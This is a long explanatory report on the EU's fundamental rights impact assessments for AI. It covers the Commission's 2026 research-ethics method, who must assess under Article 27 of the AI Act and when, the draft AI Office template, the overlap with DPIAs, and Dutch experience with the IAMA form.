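# The European Commission's Method for Assessing AI's Impact on Fundamental Rights

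## What the Commission published in 2026

In a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), an organisation works out which of people's fundamental rights an AI system could harm, and what it will do about that, before it uses the system. In May 2026 the research directorate of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued a note on how to make such an assessment. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for scientists who apply for EU research money and for the experts who review the ethics of their proposals. Alessandro Mantelero teaches law and technology at the Polytechnic University of Turin. Mihalis Kritikos, a member of the Commission's staff, coordinated the note's preparation. The acknowledgements name only these two people, though the disclaimer on the first page mentions a panel of experts.

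On 8 November 2026, PPC Land, a news site for the digital marketing industry, covered the note in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026).

The note has two parts and two annexes. Part I gives six pages of background on how AI can affect people's rights, how ethics relates to law, and where impact assessment came from. Part II sets out the method, with a template for researchers and a checklist for reviewers. Researchers rate each right separately, from low to very high, and give no numeric score. Annex I, nearly as long as Part II, collects examples of AI affecting rights, which Rijo traces to 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Annex II applies the method to one case, step by step.

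An illustration from Part I shows why the list of examples is so long. If a school gives children a companion robot, the robot's answers may carry values that nobody deliberately chose. Mantelero finds that this puts several rights at stake: the right to education, the rights of the child, freedom of thought and religion, and cultural and linguistic diversity. An assessor who looked only at how the robot handles the children's data would miss nearly all of these concerns.

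### The terms

Fundamental rights here are the rights in the Charter, which binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law. They include privacy, non-discrimination and access to health care. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a training module from the European civil-society organisation ECNL, explains that the term is "fundamental" rather than "human" rights simply because the EU and its AI Act use that wording.

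The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A firm's duties under the Act depend first on its role. The provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, while the deployer uses it under its own authority. If a software company builds a credit-scoring model and sells it to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Loan applicants are the rightsholders, the people whose rights the system may affect.

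Duties also depend on the kind of system, and the Act applies stricter rules to systems it classes as high-risk. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) describes two ways a system can fall into this class. The first is through EU product-safety law, which covers AI in products such as medical devices. The second is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as recruitment, education and policing. This legal category is separate from the "high" rating an assessor may give to a particular right, so a high-risk system can still be rated low for most of the rights it affects.

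The last term is ethics review. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, puts every proposal through an ethics appraisal, which starts with the applicant's self-assessment. Experts then screen each proposal and assess the more difficult ones more fully. Both steps take place between the deadline for proposals and the signing of the grant, according to the timeline in *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, which Fernandez-Ranada (2026) presented for the Commission. Projects must comply with the Charter as well as with ethical principles, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026). But Mantelero writes that the traditional procedure "does not specifically focus on fundamental rights", a gap the note is meant to fill.

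The AI Act does not fill this gap, because much research lies outside the Act. Mantelero made this point in June 2024 at a conference in Katowice, on a panel organised by the Commission's research ethics team. According to the summary from the Polytechnic University of Turin, the Act exempts systems that scientists develop and use solely for research and, more broadly, research and development activity in general. The Charter has no such exceptions. Mantelero concluded that the Commission should add a rights component to its own ethics procedure, however far the Act's FRIA requirement extends, and should include projects whose AI does not count as high-risk.

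### What force the note has

Under its legal notice, the note "does not constitute official EU guidance". The advice cannot create new obligations for the Commission, its agencies or other EU funding bodies, and none of them accepts responsibility for how others use it. Even a team that follows the method exactly could face objections. According to the disclaimer, the advice cannot predict the outcome of an ethics appraisal, and reviewers may well treat very similar projects differently.

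The note has no legal force, but it can still affect applicants. Rijo reports that, under the reviewers' checklist, ethics panels should ask for an assessment where a proposal lacks one, so an applicant who ignores the note may be asked for one anyway. According to Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), a guide from an international research-funding network, the self-assessment of a successful application becomes part of the grant agreement and may give rise to contractual obligations. A team that promises in its self-assessment to test its model for bias against older patients may therefore have to run that test.

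In the reader's guide, Mantelero also describes the method as "aligned with the AI Act" and with the Act's obligations on assessing effects on fundamental rights. This description is compatible with the legal notice. It concerns how the method was designed and doesn't give a completed assessment any standing before a regulator.

The note is also aligned with the Act as it stood in 2024. A footnote dates its web research to between January and May of that year, and Rijo found only the original version of the Act in it. This is consistent with the Katowice panel, where Mantelero was already presenting the framework as work in progress. The note appeared about two years later, but it doesn't mention the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, or the new application dates that followed in 2026. The omission matters little for a grant applicant, since ethics review does not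 depend on the Act's timetable, but a bank that took its deadline from the 2024 text would be wrong by more than a year.

### The other document

On 16 November 2026, eight days after the press report, the Commission's AI Office, which helps to carry out the AI Act, published a draft template for the assessments that Article 27 of the Act requires of certain deployers. The template comes from a different part of the Commission than the note and has a quite different legal status, though the two documents are easy to confuse. According to the European Commission's announcement that day, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office drew up the questionnaire under a mandate in the Act itself, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The public can comment until 15 January 2027. Once the AI Office has finalised the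 template, the deployers covered by Article 27 will have to use it and notify the results to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices the Act. Their duty begins on 2 December 2027. A bank cannot meet this duty by filling in the researchers' template from the May note, and the November template is not used in the ethics review of grant proposals.

### What "flags" means in the headline

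Annex I of the note lists AI credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance among its examples of uses that can affect consumer protection. Rijo's headline describes credit scoring and insurance pricing as flagged by the method, which a reader could easily take for a warning to the industry. The note makes no finding against any bank or insurer, and as an advisory paper for scientists, it could not have banned either practice.

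The choice of examples was also unsurprising, because Annex III of the AI Act already lists both uses as high-risk, which subjects them to duties without prohibiting them. *Recital 48* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes consumer protection among the Charter rights that matter when lawmakers decide whether a system is high-risk. In other places, the annex covers more rights than the Act does. Lasek-Markey and Hogan count 23 rights that the Act identifies and argue that AI can affect others too, while Mantelero's examples draw on 35 articles of the Charter.

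Rijo gives banks and insurers a better reason to read the note, which is that it shows how Brussels thinks about the kind of check they will soon face. This is partly right. The note is good evidence of how one scholar and one research ethics team think, but weaker evidence of what the AI Office will ask, because the Office has built its own questionnaire around the wording of Article 27.

### Where the idea came from

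The FRIA grew out of a debate about companies and human rights that did not involve AI. In June 2008 John Ruggie, the UN's Special Representative on business and human rights, recommended only that the UN Human Rights Council support a framework with three pillars. Under it, states have a duty to protect people against abuses by third parties, including businesses. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means acting with due diligence to avoid infringing them and addressing harm in which they are involved. Victims need better access to a remedy. The Council welcomed the framework unanimously. Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* records that on 16 June 2011 the Council endorsed, again without dissent, the Guiding Principles that put the framework into practice.

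Companies use human rights impact assessments to carry out due diligence. Before opening a mine or signing up a supplier, a company assesses how the project would affect workers and neighbours, and changes the plan where it can. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the FRIA to this practice. However, the Guiding Principles are not binding law, so a company that skips the assessment does not breach a treaty.

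EU law supplied a second model, which is compulsory, unlike the first. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where the processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. A DPIA is meant to look beyond privacy, but Mantelero argues, in a passage of the note that Rijo quotes, that in practice "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited". If so, there is a reason for a separate assessment, which would be much harder to justify if DPIAs were as broad as the GDPR intends.

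By 2020 European bodies were applying the idea to AI. An expert group drew up a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI for the Commission and told developers to carry out a FRIA before starting on it. Insight Centre's *Fundamental Rights* reproduces this instruction, along with sample questions on discrimination. For a report on AI published that December, FRA (2020) interviewed people who work with such systems. Most of them knew that data protection could be a concern and some mentioned discrimination, but they were less aware of risks to human dignity, access to justice or consumer protection. A full chapter of the report, FRA's *Fundamental rights impact assessment*, presents the FRIA as a practical remedy.

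The Commission nonetheless left the assessment out when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and members of the European Parliament objected. At a committee debate on 30 June 2022, with some 3,000 amendments under consideration, Brando Benifei, one of the members steering the bill, called the assessment "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*.

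Parliament added a requirement to assess the impact on fundamental rights in its amendments of 14 June 2023 (European Parliament, 2024). The amendments replaced the Commission's word "user" with "deployer" and added Article 29a, which would have required deployers to make an assessment before using any system on the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure. Deployers would have had to consider the effects on marginalised groups and the environment, and to draw up a detailed plan for reducing the harms they found. A deployer that could not produce such a plan would have had to refrain from using the system and inform the authorities. Deployers other than small and medium-sized firms would also have had to consult bodies representing the people affected, such as equality bodies and consumer agencies, and give them six weeks to reply.

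Negotiations with the member states removed or weakened some of this. The final Act of 2024 kept the assessment and the word "deployer" but dropped the express duty to refrain. As ECNL points out, it only encourages consultation, and does so in its preamble. It also narrowed the range of those who must make an assessment, a change that Mantelero traces in the 2024 paper. Most private companies are now exempt, but banks that score borrowers and insurers that price life and health cover must still make one.

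## Who must carry out an assessment, and when

Under Article 27 of the AI Act, whether an organisation must carry out a FRIA depends on what its AI system does and what kind of organisation it is. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the Act's current wording with the July 2026 amendments marked.

### Does Article 27 apply?

Whether an assessment is required depends first on the system. Article 27 covers only uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It excludes critical infrastructure, so a city does not have to assess AI that works as a safety component in its water supply. AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical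 device, needs no FRIA, even in a public hospital.

A system on the list can still avoid being classed as high-risk if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, simplified registration for such systems. The provider must still document its reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it. The Act does not allow this exemption for systems that profile people, so few credit-scoring models could qualify.

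If the system qualifies, whether an assessment is required depends on the deployer. Public bodies must make one for every remaining use in Annex III, and so must private organisations that provide public services. According to *Unlocking Ethical AI*, a guide by the law firm Timelex, the Act's preamble gives education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of such services. Article 27 does not define a public service, so a private school or a housing association may be unsure whether it provides one.

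For credit and insurance, whether a deployer needs a FRIA depends only on how it uses the AI. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals or sets their credit score, so a furniture chain that scores customers who want to pay in instalments would need a FRIA just as a bank would. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Neither point covers a lender that scores only companies, since both concern natural persons.

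| Deployer and use | FRIA under Article 27? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Municipality deciding who gets welfare benefits | Yes | Public body, Annex III use |
| Bank scoring loan applicants | Yes | Point 5(b) |
| Bank using a separate system to detect fraud | No | Point 5(b) excludes fraud detection |
| Life insurer setting individual premiums | Yes | Point 5(c) |
| Car insurer setting individual premiums | No | Point 5(c) is limited to life and health cover |
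| Public university filtering job applications | Yes | Public body, Annex III use |
| Private retailer filtering job applications | No | Private firm that provides no public service |

A gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport photo probably needs no FRIA, although Timelex lists biometric passport checks by a public body at an airport as an example of a use that needs one. Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, and its entry on border control excludes the verification of travel documents. A camera system that picks faces out of a crowd and searches for them in a database would need a FRIA.

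### What the assessment must contain

Article 27(1) requires six elements:

1. a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose;
2. the period over which the deployer intends to use the system, and how often;
3. the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect in its specific context;
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information the provider has supplied;
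5. a description of how the deployer will put human oversight into practice, following the instructions for use;
6. the measures the deployer will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

Only the fourth element deals directly with harm, and it relies on information from the provider. A bank that buys a scoring model can describe its own customers, but it depends on the seller to learn, for instance, how accurate the model is for people with short credit histories.

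The sixth element concerns what happens once a risk has materialised. A bank could satisfy the wording with a complaints desk and an escalation procedure while leaving the model unchanged. This is weaker than the European Parliament's 2023 version, which required a plan for reducing harms.

### Before first use, and afterwards

The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on a FRIA it has already made, or on an existing assessment by the provider. A bank that extends one scoring model from car loans to motorcycle loans can reasonably reuse its own FRIA. Relying entirely on the provider's assessment is harder to justify, since a provider with forty client banks knows little about each bank's customers.

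If the deployer judges that any of the six elements has changed or gone out of date once the system is running, Article 27 requires it to update the information. The article does not require a new FRIA, but Timelex advises one when, for example, the deployer notices effects on children or disabled people that it had not foreseen.

After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits the completed template. The deployer may be exempt from notifying if the authority has allowed the system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the results, so a bank can start using the system after notifying the authority, without waiting for a reply.

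Timelex doubts that notification achieves much, because the Act does not clearly require specific measures from the deployer, or impose any other consequence, once the authority has the results. That is a fair reading of Article 27 alone, but other articles fill part of the gap. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. Under Article 82, an authority that evaluates a system and finds a risk to fundamental rights must require corrective measures, even if the system otherwise complies with the Act. Article 77 also lets equality bodies and similar institutions obtain documents from the authority, including a notified FRIA, where they need them for their work. All of these powers depend on someone reading the file and deciding to act, which Article 27 does not guarantee.

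### Penalties

The Act leaves the penalty for a missing FRIA largely to the member states. Under Article 99, they must set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which may include fines, warnings and other non-monetary measures. The article also sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaches of certain listed provisions. For example, a deployer that breaches its general duties under Article 26, such as by ignoring the instructions for use, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 27, which requires the FRIA, is not on that list, so a bank that never makes an assessment could face quite different consequences in different member states.

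EU bodies, rather than national authorities, supervise some deployers. The AI Office supervises certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group and those embedded in very large online platforms or search engines. In these cases, the new Article 75c applies the €15 million or 3% maximum to any infringement, "including those not listed". The AI Office's power extends to deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider, so a bank that buys its scoring model from an outside firm remains under national supervision. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees EU institutions that deploy AI and can fine them up to €750,000 for breaches of this kind.

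Public authorities may not be fined at all, because each member state decides how far its own authorities can be fined. Separately, any deployer that gives an authority incorrect or misleading answers to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures is the maximum for each fine.

### When the duty begins

Article 27 applies from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed it by sixteen months. Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up their authorities. High-risk systems inside regulated products have until 2 August 2028, but Article 27 does not concern them.

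Clancy (2026) reported in June, in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, that banks were pleased with the delay, although from August they would still have to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. Civil society groups were unhappy with the delay. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* calls it the most consequential of the amendments and predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the rules begin.

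Providers have a reason to release high-risk systems before the start date. Under the revised Article 111, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already on the market or in service before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that puts a scoring model into service in November 2027 and leaves the design alone would have no duty to assess it in 2028. The preamble to the amendments extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A lender that buys an unchanged older product in 2028 could argue that it is also exempt, but this argument is less secure because the duty in Article 27 depends on the deployer's own first use. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

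The amendments also changed Article 27 itself, but only its last two paragraphs, which cover data protection assessments and the template. They did not change the scope, the six elements, the duty to assess before first use or the duty to notify. In *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, Fazlioglu counts the new wording among the package's "greater allowances" for deployers.

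### The draft template

The AI Office's draft questionnaire of 16 November 2026 turns the elements of Article 27(1) into questions, in the same order. A draft explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers need to make an assessment, when they need to make it, and how their duty relates to the provider's. These are the points that a housing association, or a lender with an older product, most needs clarified. Once the AI Office adopts the final questionnaire, deployers will be able to fill it in through an automated tool on the Commission's online information platform for the Act.

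The AI Office invited deployers who will fall under Article 27 to try the draft on one of their own systems, and they had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. A public consultation is running alongside the trial until 15 January 2027. According to the European Commission, the AI Office may have to choose among the volunteers, and would then seek a balance of sectors, uses, member states, and types and sizes of deployer. The trial could matter more than the written comments because it will show whether a small lender can complete the form without hiring consultants.

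The Commission's announcement mentions no rating of likelihood or severity, and Article 27(1) does not require one. The research note has the assessor rate every affected right on a four-level scale. But the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as Timelex notes, so even without a rating, a deployer can hardly describe "specific risks of harm" without some view of both. It may express that view in a sentence instead of a grade.

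The two documents also sort harms differently. Article 27 sorts them by the people affected, so a bank might write one passage about young applicants and another about recent migrants. The research note sorts them by right, so the same bank would consider non-discrimination, then privacy, then consumer protection. A bank could usefully do both, with the ratings as working papers to support its answers to the questionnaire, provided it does not send the authority the ratings instead of the answers.

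The draft has drawn few early reactions. Uuk (2026) summarised it in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* eight days after publication and reported no objections. In April 2025, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) had urged the Commission to consult the public meaningfully when developing the template and to write guidance on carrying out the assessments. The November consultation and the explanatory notice partly meet both requests.

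### If there is already a DPIA

A bank that scores loan applicants with AI will usually need a DPIA as well. Both assessments come before the activity starts, and the same staff may well write them. The GDPR requires an organisation to consult its data protection authority only if a high risk remains after the planned safeguards, whereas Article 27 requires it to notify the market surveillance authority of every FRIA, whatever the result.

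Article 27(4) governs the overlap between the FRIA and the DPIA. In the 2024 version, the FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met any of the obligations in Article 27. Since July 2026 the deployer may instead cross-refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, but only for obligations the DPIA already meets. The template must allow for both options. For a credit-scoring system, the bank could probably reuse the DPIA's description of its process and of the people affected with little editing, but it could reuse an analysis of discrimination only if the DPIA contained one.

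Article 26(9) requires deployers to use what the provider has disclosed about the system when they write the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A bank that asks its supplier for error rates by age group can use the answer in both the DPIA and the fundamental rights impact assessment.

How much of a DPIA is worth reusing depends on how well it deals with rights other than data protection. The research note is pessimistic about this. In a passage that Rijo quotes, Mantelero argues that people who use a DPIA to assess other rights justify their decision in data protection terms, which hides their reasoning about those rights. For example, a bank might conclude that its model is acceptable because it has a legal basis, uses no more data than it needs and deletes records on time, even if the model turns down applicants from poor neighbourhoods at twice the usual rate.

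The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly Mantelero's own analysis of DPIA practice. Outsiders cannot easily check it, since the GDPR does not oblige organisations to publish their DPIAs. There is some indirect support: FRA's 2020 interviewees knew data protection better than most other rights, which left them poorly prepared for a broad assessment. Forms can also narrow an assessor's view. In DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from Catalonia, the headings in the data protection half mostly follow GDPR principles such as minimisation and storage limitation, and only one short heading covers risks to people. This evidence does not show how often or how badly real DPIAs overlook other rights.

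If Mantelero is right, the 2026 amendment creates a risk that hurried compliance teams may paste in the data protection analysis and treat the fourth element as done. The old wording made clear that a FRIA had to add something to the DPIA, while the new wording emphasises what deployers can reuse. The size of the risk will depend largely on whether the final template includes direct questions about other rights. The design of DPIAs also matters. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has undertaken to create a standard form for them, according to its *Help make GDPR compliance easy for organisations*.

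### Outside Article 27

The Act's research exemption covers a team applying for EU funding to study loan decisions with an experimental model, although ethics reviewers may still ask the team for an assessment. The exemption applies only while the model is used for research. If a bank later uses the model to score real applicants, the bank becomes a deployer under point 5(b) and must carry out its own FRIA.

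Article 27 places no duty on providers, but they must still consider fundamental rights. Mantelero argues in the 2024 paper that several of the Act's procedures besides Article 27 involve assessing the impact on rights. For example, Annex IV requires the technical file that the provider of a high-risk system prepares to describe foreseeable sources of risk to fundamental rights, including discrimination. The provider does this before the deployer carries out its FRIA, and the file supplies some of the information for the FRIA's fourth element.

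Many private firms use high-risk AI but do not fall under Article 27, such as a retailer that uses it to filter job applications. The retailer must still tell applicants that it uses the system. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant who believes that the decision harmed their fundamental rights can demand an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority without losing other legal remedies. The applicant can therefore also sue under employment equality law, and the retailer cannot defend itself by arguing that it had no duty to make a FRIA.

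A completed FRIA is no defence either, since Article 27 gives no immunity to deployers who comply with it. It may help a bank show that it took care, but it may also show that the bank knew of a risk and went ahead. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions under Directive 2020/1828, because Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that directive covers. From December 2027, a bank that skips its assessment could face such an action even in a member state where the fine is small.

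## Describing the system and finding the rights at stake

The research note's method begins with a stage called planning, scoping and risk identification. The assessor describes the AI system and its setting, then identifies whose rights the system could affect and which ones. The later ratings depend on this stage because the assessor won't rate a right that hasn't been listed.

Mantelero gives the reasoning for this stage in the 2024 paper, but the Dutch government has a longer set of concrete questions. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of a form known in English as the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. Utrecht University developed the form for the interior ministry in 2021.

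Dutch public bodies have used the form for several years, so there is some evidence of how such questions work in practice. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), from the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, carried out an evaluation for the ministry of ten assessments that five public organisations had completed using the 2021 version. The organisations volunteered and the sample is small, so the evaluation shows where assessors go wrong but not how common each mistake is.

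### Is AI needed?

The assessor asks what need the system is supposed to meet and whether something other than AI would meet it, and only then asks what the system might do to people's rights. Suppose a municipality is slow to decide on housing benefit. It could buy a model that picks out applications for closer checking, but it could also shorten the application form or hire more clerks.

Mantelero has the team consider alternatives at the start of the assessment and again at the end. At the start, the team knows what it wants to achieve but little about the possible harm, so it compares the options mainly on cost and expected results. If it waited until the end to do this, it would already have spent most of its budget on the model. The second comparison takes into account the risks that remain after the team's safeguards. If the municipality's model still misjudges applicants with irregular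 incomes, the shorter form may now be the better choice, even if it saves less time.

The Dutch form also asks about alternatives twice. Gerards and colleagues first ask what alternatives exist and why this type of algorithm suits the goal best. Much later, once the team has judged how seriously the algorithm interferes with a right, they ask whether the team could reach the goal without it, by means less harmful to rights. A brief look at the alternatives is enough for a minor interference, but the standard rises with the seriousness of the interference, and for a very serious one there must really be no other way. A team that cannot justify the algorithm by this standard has to rethink its plan.

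Many of the Dutch teams did this part badly. In three of the ten assessments, Blijden and colleagues could not tell what problem the algorithm was meant to solve, which made it hard to judge later whether it was necessary. Teams left the necessity test incomplete more often than any other, mainly because they had not examined alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. Some defended the algorithm's effectiveness only by saying it improved on the old way of working.

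Timing explains part of this. In interviews, the organisations said they had hardly discussed the reasons for a project before the assessment, and by then the algorithm sometimes already existed. Research applicants are better placed because they write their proposals before they build anything, but a team answering a funding call for AI projects has little reason to conclude that AI is unnecessary.

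### What the system does, and where

The description should cover the model, its data and how people will use the results. Gerards and colleagues ask what type of algorithm it is, where its training data come from, and whether those data resemble the cases it will be used on. They also ask which decisions staff will base on the output and whether staff can depart from it. The team also records where, how often and for how long the organisation will use the system, and whether it might later use it for something else.

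The setting matters because the same model can affect different rights in different places. If a model predicts which pupils will fall behind, a school could use it to offer those pupils extra lessons or to refuse them admission. A model trained on skewed data will be skewed in almost any setting, so Gerards and colleagues go too far when they say that an algorithm in itself does not cause unwanted effects and that these always come from its use and context. But their claim is a useful warning to teams that describe only the software.

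If a system combines several algorithms, a team using the Dutch form describes each one separately, preferably starting with the last in the chain because it is closest to the policy goal. The team still assesses the effects on people for the system as a whole. Generative AI is harder to describe, partly because an organisation usually builds on a model trained by an outside supplier. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge that the organisation generally cannot find out what data the model was trained on or what biases the model has. The assessment also needs a single clear purpose, which a general-purpose system may lack.

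The ten Dutch assessments were strongest on the setting, though every team fully answered only the question about the period of use. They were much weaker on data. Blijden and colleagues found that teams had no shared idea of what "bias" or "representative" meant. Many wrote about data quality instead, but accurate and complete records can still come mostly from one part of the population. Other teams named the person who checks the data but did not say what the check had found.

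### Who could be affected?

Rightsholders include people who never use the system. If a hospital introduces AI that summarises conversations between doctors and patients, the rightsholders include the patients, the relatives they talk about, and the doctors whose words the system records.

Organisations easily lose sight of these people. In four of the ten Dutch assessments, the answers about effects on citizens were incomplete, and Blijden and colleagues noticed that teams often answered from the organisation's point of view. A benefits office that answers this way will record faster decisions but may overlook the claimant whose payment stops by mistake.

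Lasek-Markey and Hogan argued in 2025 that even a careful list of groups can obscure who is at greatest risk. They want assessments to consider intersectionality, the way several forms of disadvantage combine into one that none of them explains alone. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 8% of women, 8% of men, 8% of people with a migrant background and 8% of people without one. An assessor who checks sex and migrant background separately will find no difference. But if the four combined groups are equal in size, the system could still be wrongly refusing 12% of women with a migrant background and 4% of women without one.

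Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out that the EU's Court of Justice has so far refused to recognise discrimination on combined grounds. In the *Parris* case, about a survivor's pension denied to a same-sex partner, the court found no discrimination on grounds of age or sexual orientation. It has also declined to treat the dismissal of Muslim women who wore headscarves at work as discrimination on the combined grounds of religion and gender. An assessor who looks only for groups that the court would recognise could therefore miss people the system harms.

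The two scholars also draw on the "vulnerable subject" theory of the legal scholar Martha Albertson Fineman. Fineman rejects the assumption that the typical person is a competent adult and treats vulnerability as part of everyone's life, especially at its beginning and end. An assessor applying the theory would ask who could be at a disadvantage in the setting being assessed, such as a child talking to a chatbot or a patient who has just had bad news.

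Lasek-Markey and Hogan argue convincingly about the law and the arithmetic of combined groups, but they do not test their argument on completed assessments. Groups shrink quickly as characteristics are combined. A research team with 300 participants may have only four older women with a disability, too few to calculate a meaningful error rate. The team can still record this gap and interview the four women.

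### From function to Charter article

To find the rights at stake, the assessor starts with what the system does, considers how that could go wrong for each group of rightsholders, and looks for the matching articles of the Charter. Mantelero's note illustrates these steps with personalised medicine and the companion robot mentioned earlier.

| Function | What could go wrong | Charter articles |
|---|---|---|
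| AI helps doctors choose treatment for individual patients | The advice is worse for groups that the data under-represent | 35 (health care), 21 (non-discrimination) |
| A companion robot talks with pupils at school | The robot's answers promote particular values | 14 (education), 24 (rights of the child), 10 (thought, conscience and religion), 22 (cultural, religious and linguistic diversity) |

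In the medical example, a single flaw affects two rights because patients from an under-represented group may receive unsuitable treatment, and more often than others do. The search for rights can also reveal new rightsholders, as in the robot example. Article 14 protects the right of parents to have their children taught in line with their convictions, so the team has to consider parents as well as pupils.

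For systems that make or support decisions, Mantelero separates the effect of the decision itself from the harm caused when the system makes a bad decision, using access to health services as the example. If a clinic has 50 places for 80 patients, 30 will go without, whoever makes the selection. The shortage and the clinic's rules for handling it limit those patients' access to health care. But if the system misreads a patient's records and wrongly denies them a place, the AI causes the harm.

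The two problems need different remedies. Better data may correct the misread records, but it will not create a 51st place. An assessor who ignores this distinction might blame the AI for every refusal, and the assessment would then reveal little about the system itself. But a deployer could also use the distinction to dismiss a harsh rule as mere policy, even though the system applies it to far more people, and with fewer exceptions, than clerks did.

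The assessor also needs a sufficiently complete list of rights. The list in the AI Act's preamble is not enough. Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out that it omits the right to asylum and the protection against removal and extradition (Articles 18 and 19 of the Charter), even though Annex III covers AI that helps to examine asylum applications. They also argue that assessing rights one at a time can miss damage to the institutions on which those rights depend. For instance, AI-generated disinformation may weaken the election itself as well as mislead individual voters.

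To deal with the long list of rights, Gerards and colleagues have the whole team brainstorm which ones the algorithm could harm or protect, then narrow these to the ones it will realistically affect. A lawyer then checks whether specific legislation or case law already settles the matter. For example, if an equal treatment act sets conditions for treating people differently, the team applies those conditions instead of inventing its own test.

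### What a checklist can and cannot do

A fixed list of questions helps a team that has never assessed fundamental rights by prompting it to consider things it would otherwise forget. It also leaves a record that others can examine. But whoever writes the list cannot foresee every system and setting, and a team can answer every question without thinking hard. Mantelero discusses these limits in the 2024 paper and criticises the 2021 version of the Dutch model.

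The second version appeared in February 2026. According to a Dutch government notice, *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (Digital Government, 2026), Utrecht University simplified the form, moved the explanations into a separate document and marked the questions that correspond to Article 27 of the AI Act. Organisations can also use the form for influential algorithms that are not AI. Those that completed the old version do not have to start again.

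The new form has 68 numbered questions before the closing part, while the old one had 57 in total, so it is not obviously shorter. Teams can skip some of the new questions. For example, if existing law already provides a clear answer, they can skip the questions on how serious an interference is.

Gerards and colleagues insist that the form is a tool for discussion, not a checklist. They recommend that four to seven people, including at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, meet in person with someone to lead the discussion. They suggest two two-hour sessions, a break for legal research and a final one-hour session. This may be optimistic, since the organisations in the evaluation took from one week to a year and a half.

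Blijden and colleagues rated four of the ten assessments as high in quality. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. In the part on human rights, 35% of the answers were incomplete. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. The six privacy assessments that came with the forms were all reasonable to excellent, which suggests that the organisations could complete an assessment properly when they knew the subject.

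The exercise was sometimes useful even when the form was poor. All the organisations told the evaluators that the questions had started an ethical discussion that had barely taken place before. That discussion was valuable, but the evidence for it is the organisations' own account, and an unrecorded discussion does not help an applicant challenge the loss of a benefit. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), produced with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the assessment to a checklist "inherently dangerous". ECNL says the assessment has to inform the decision to use a system, not merely justify it afterwards.

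### Who should take part?

Experts from different fields may not see a system as the people affected by it would. In the Dutch sessions, mixed teams worked fairly well on the system's purpose and technology. But Blijden and colleagues heard that participants quickly fell back on their own interests or position when they reached human rights. Some groups also turned sooner to the rights the algorithm might benefit.

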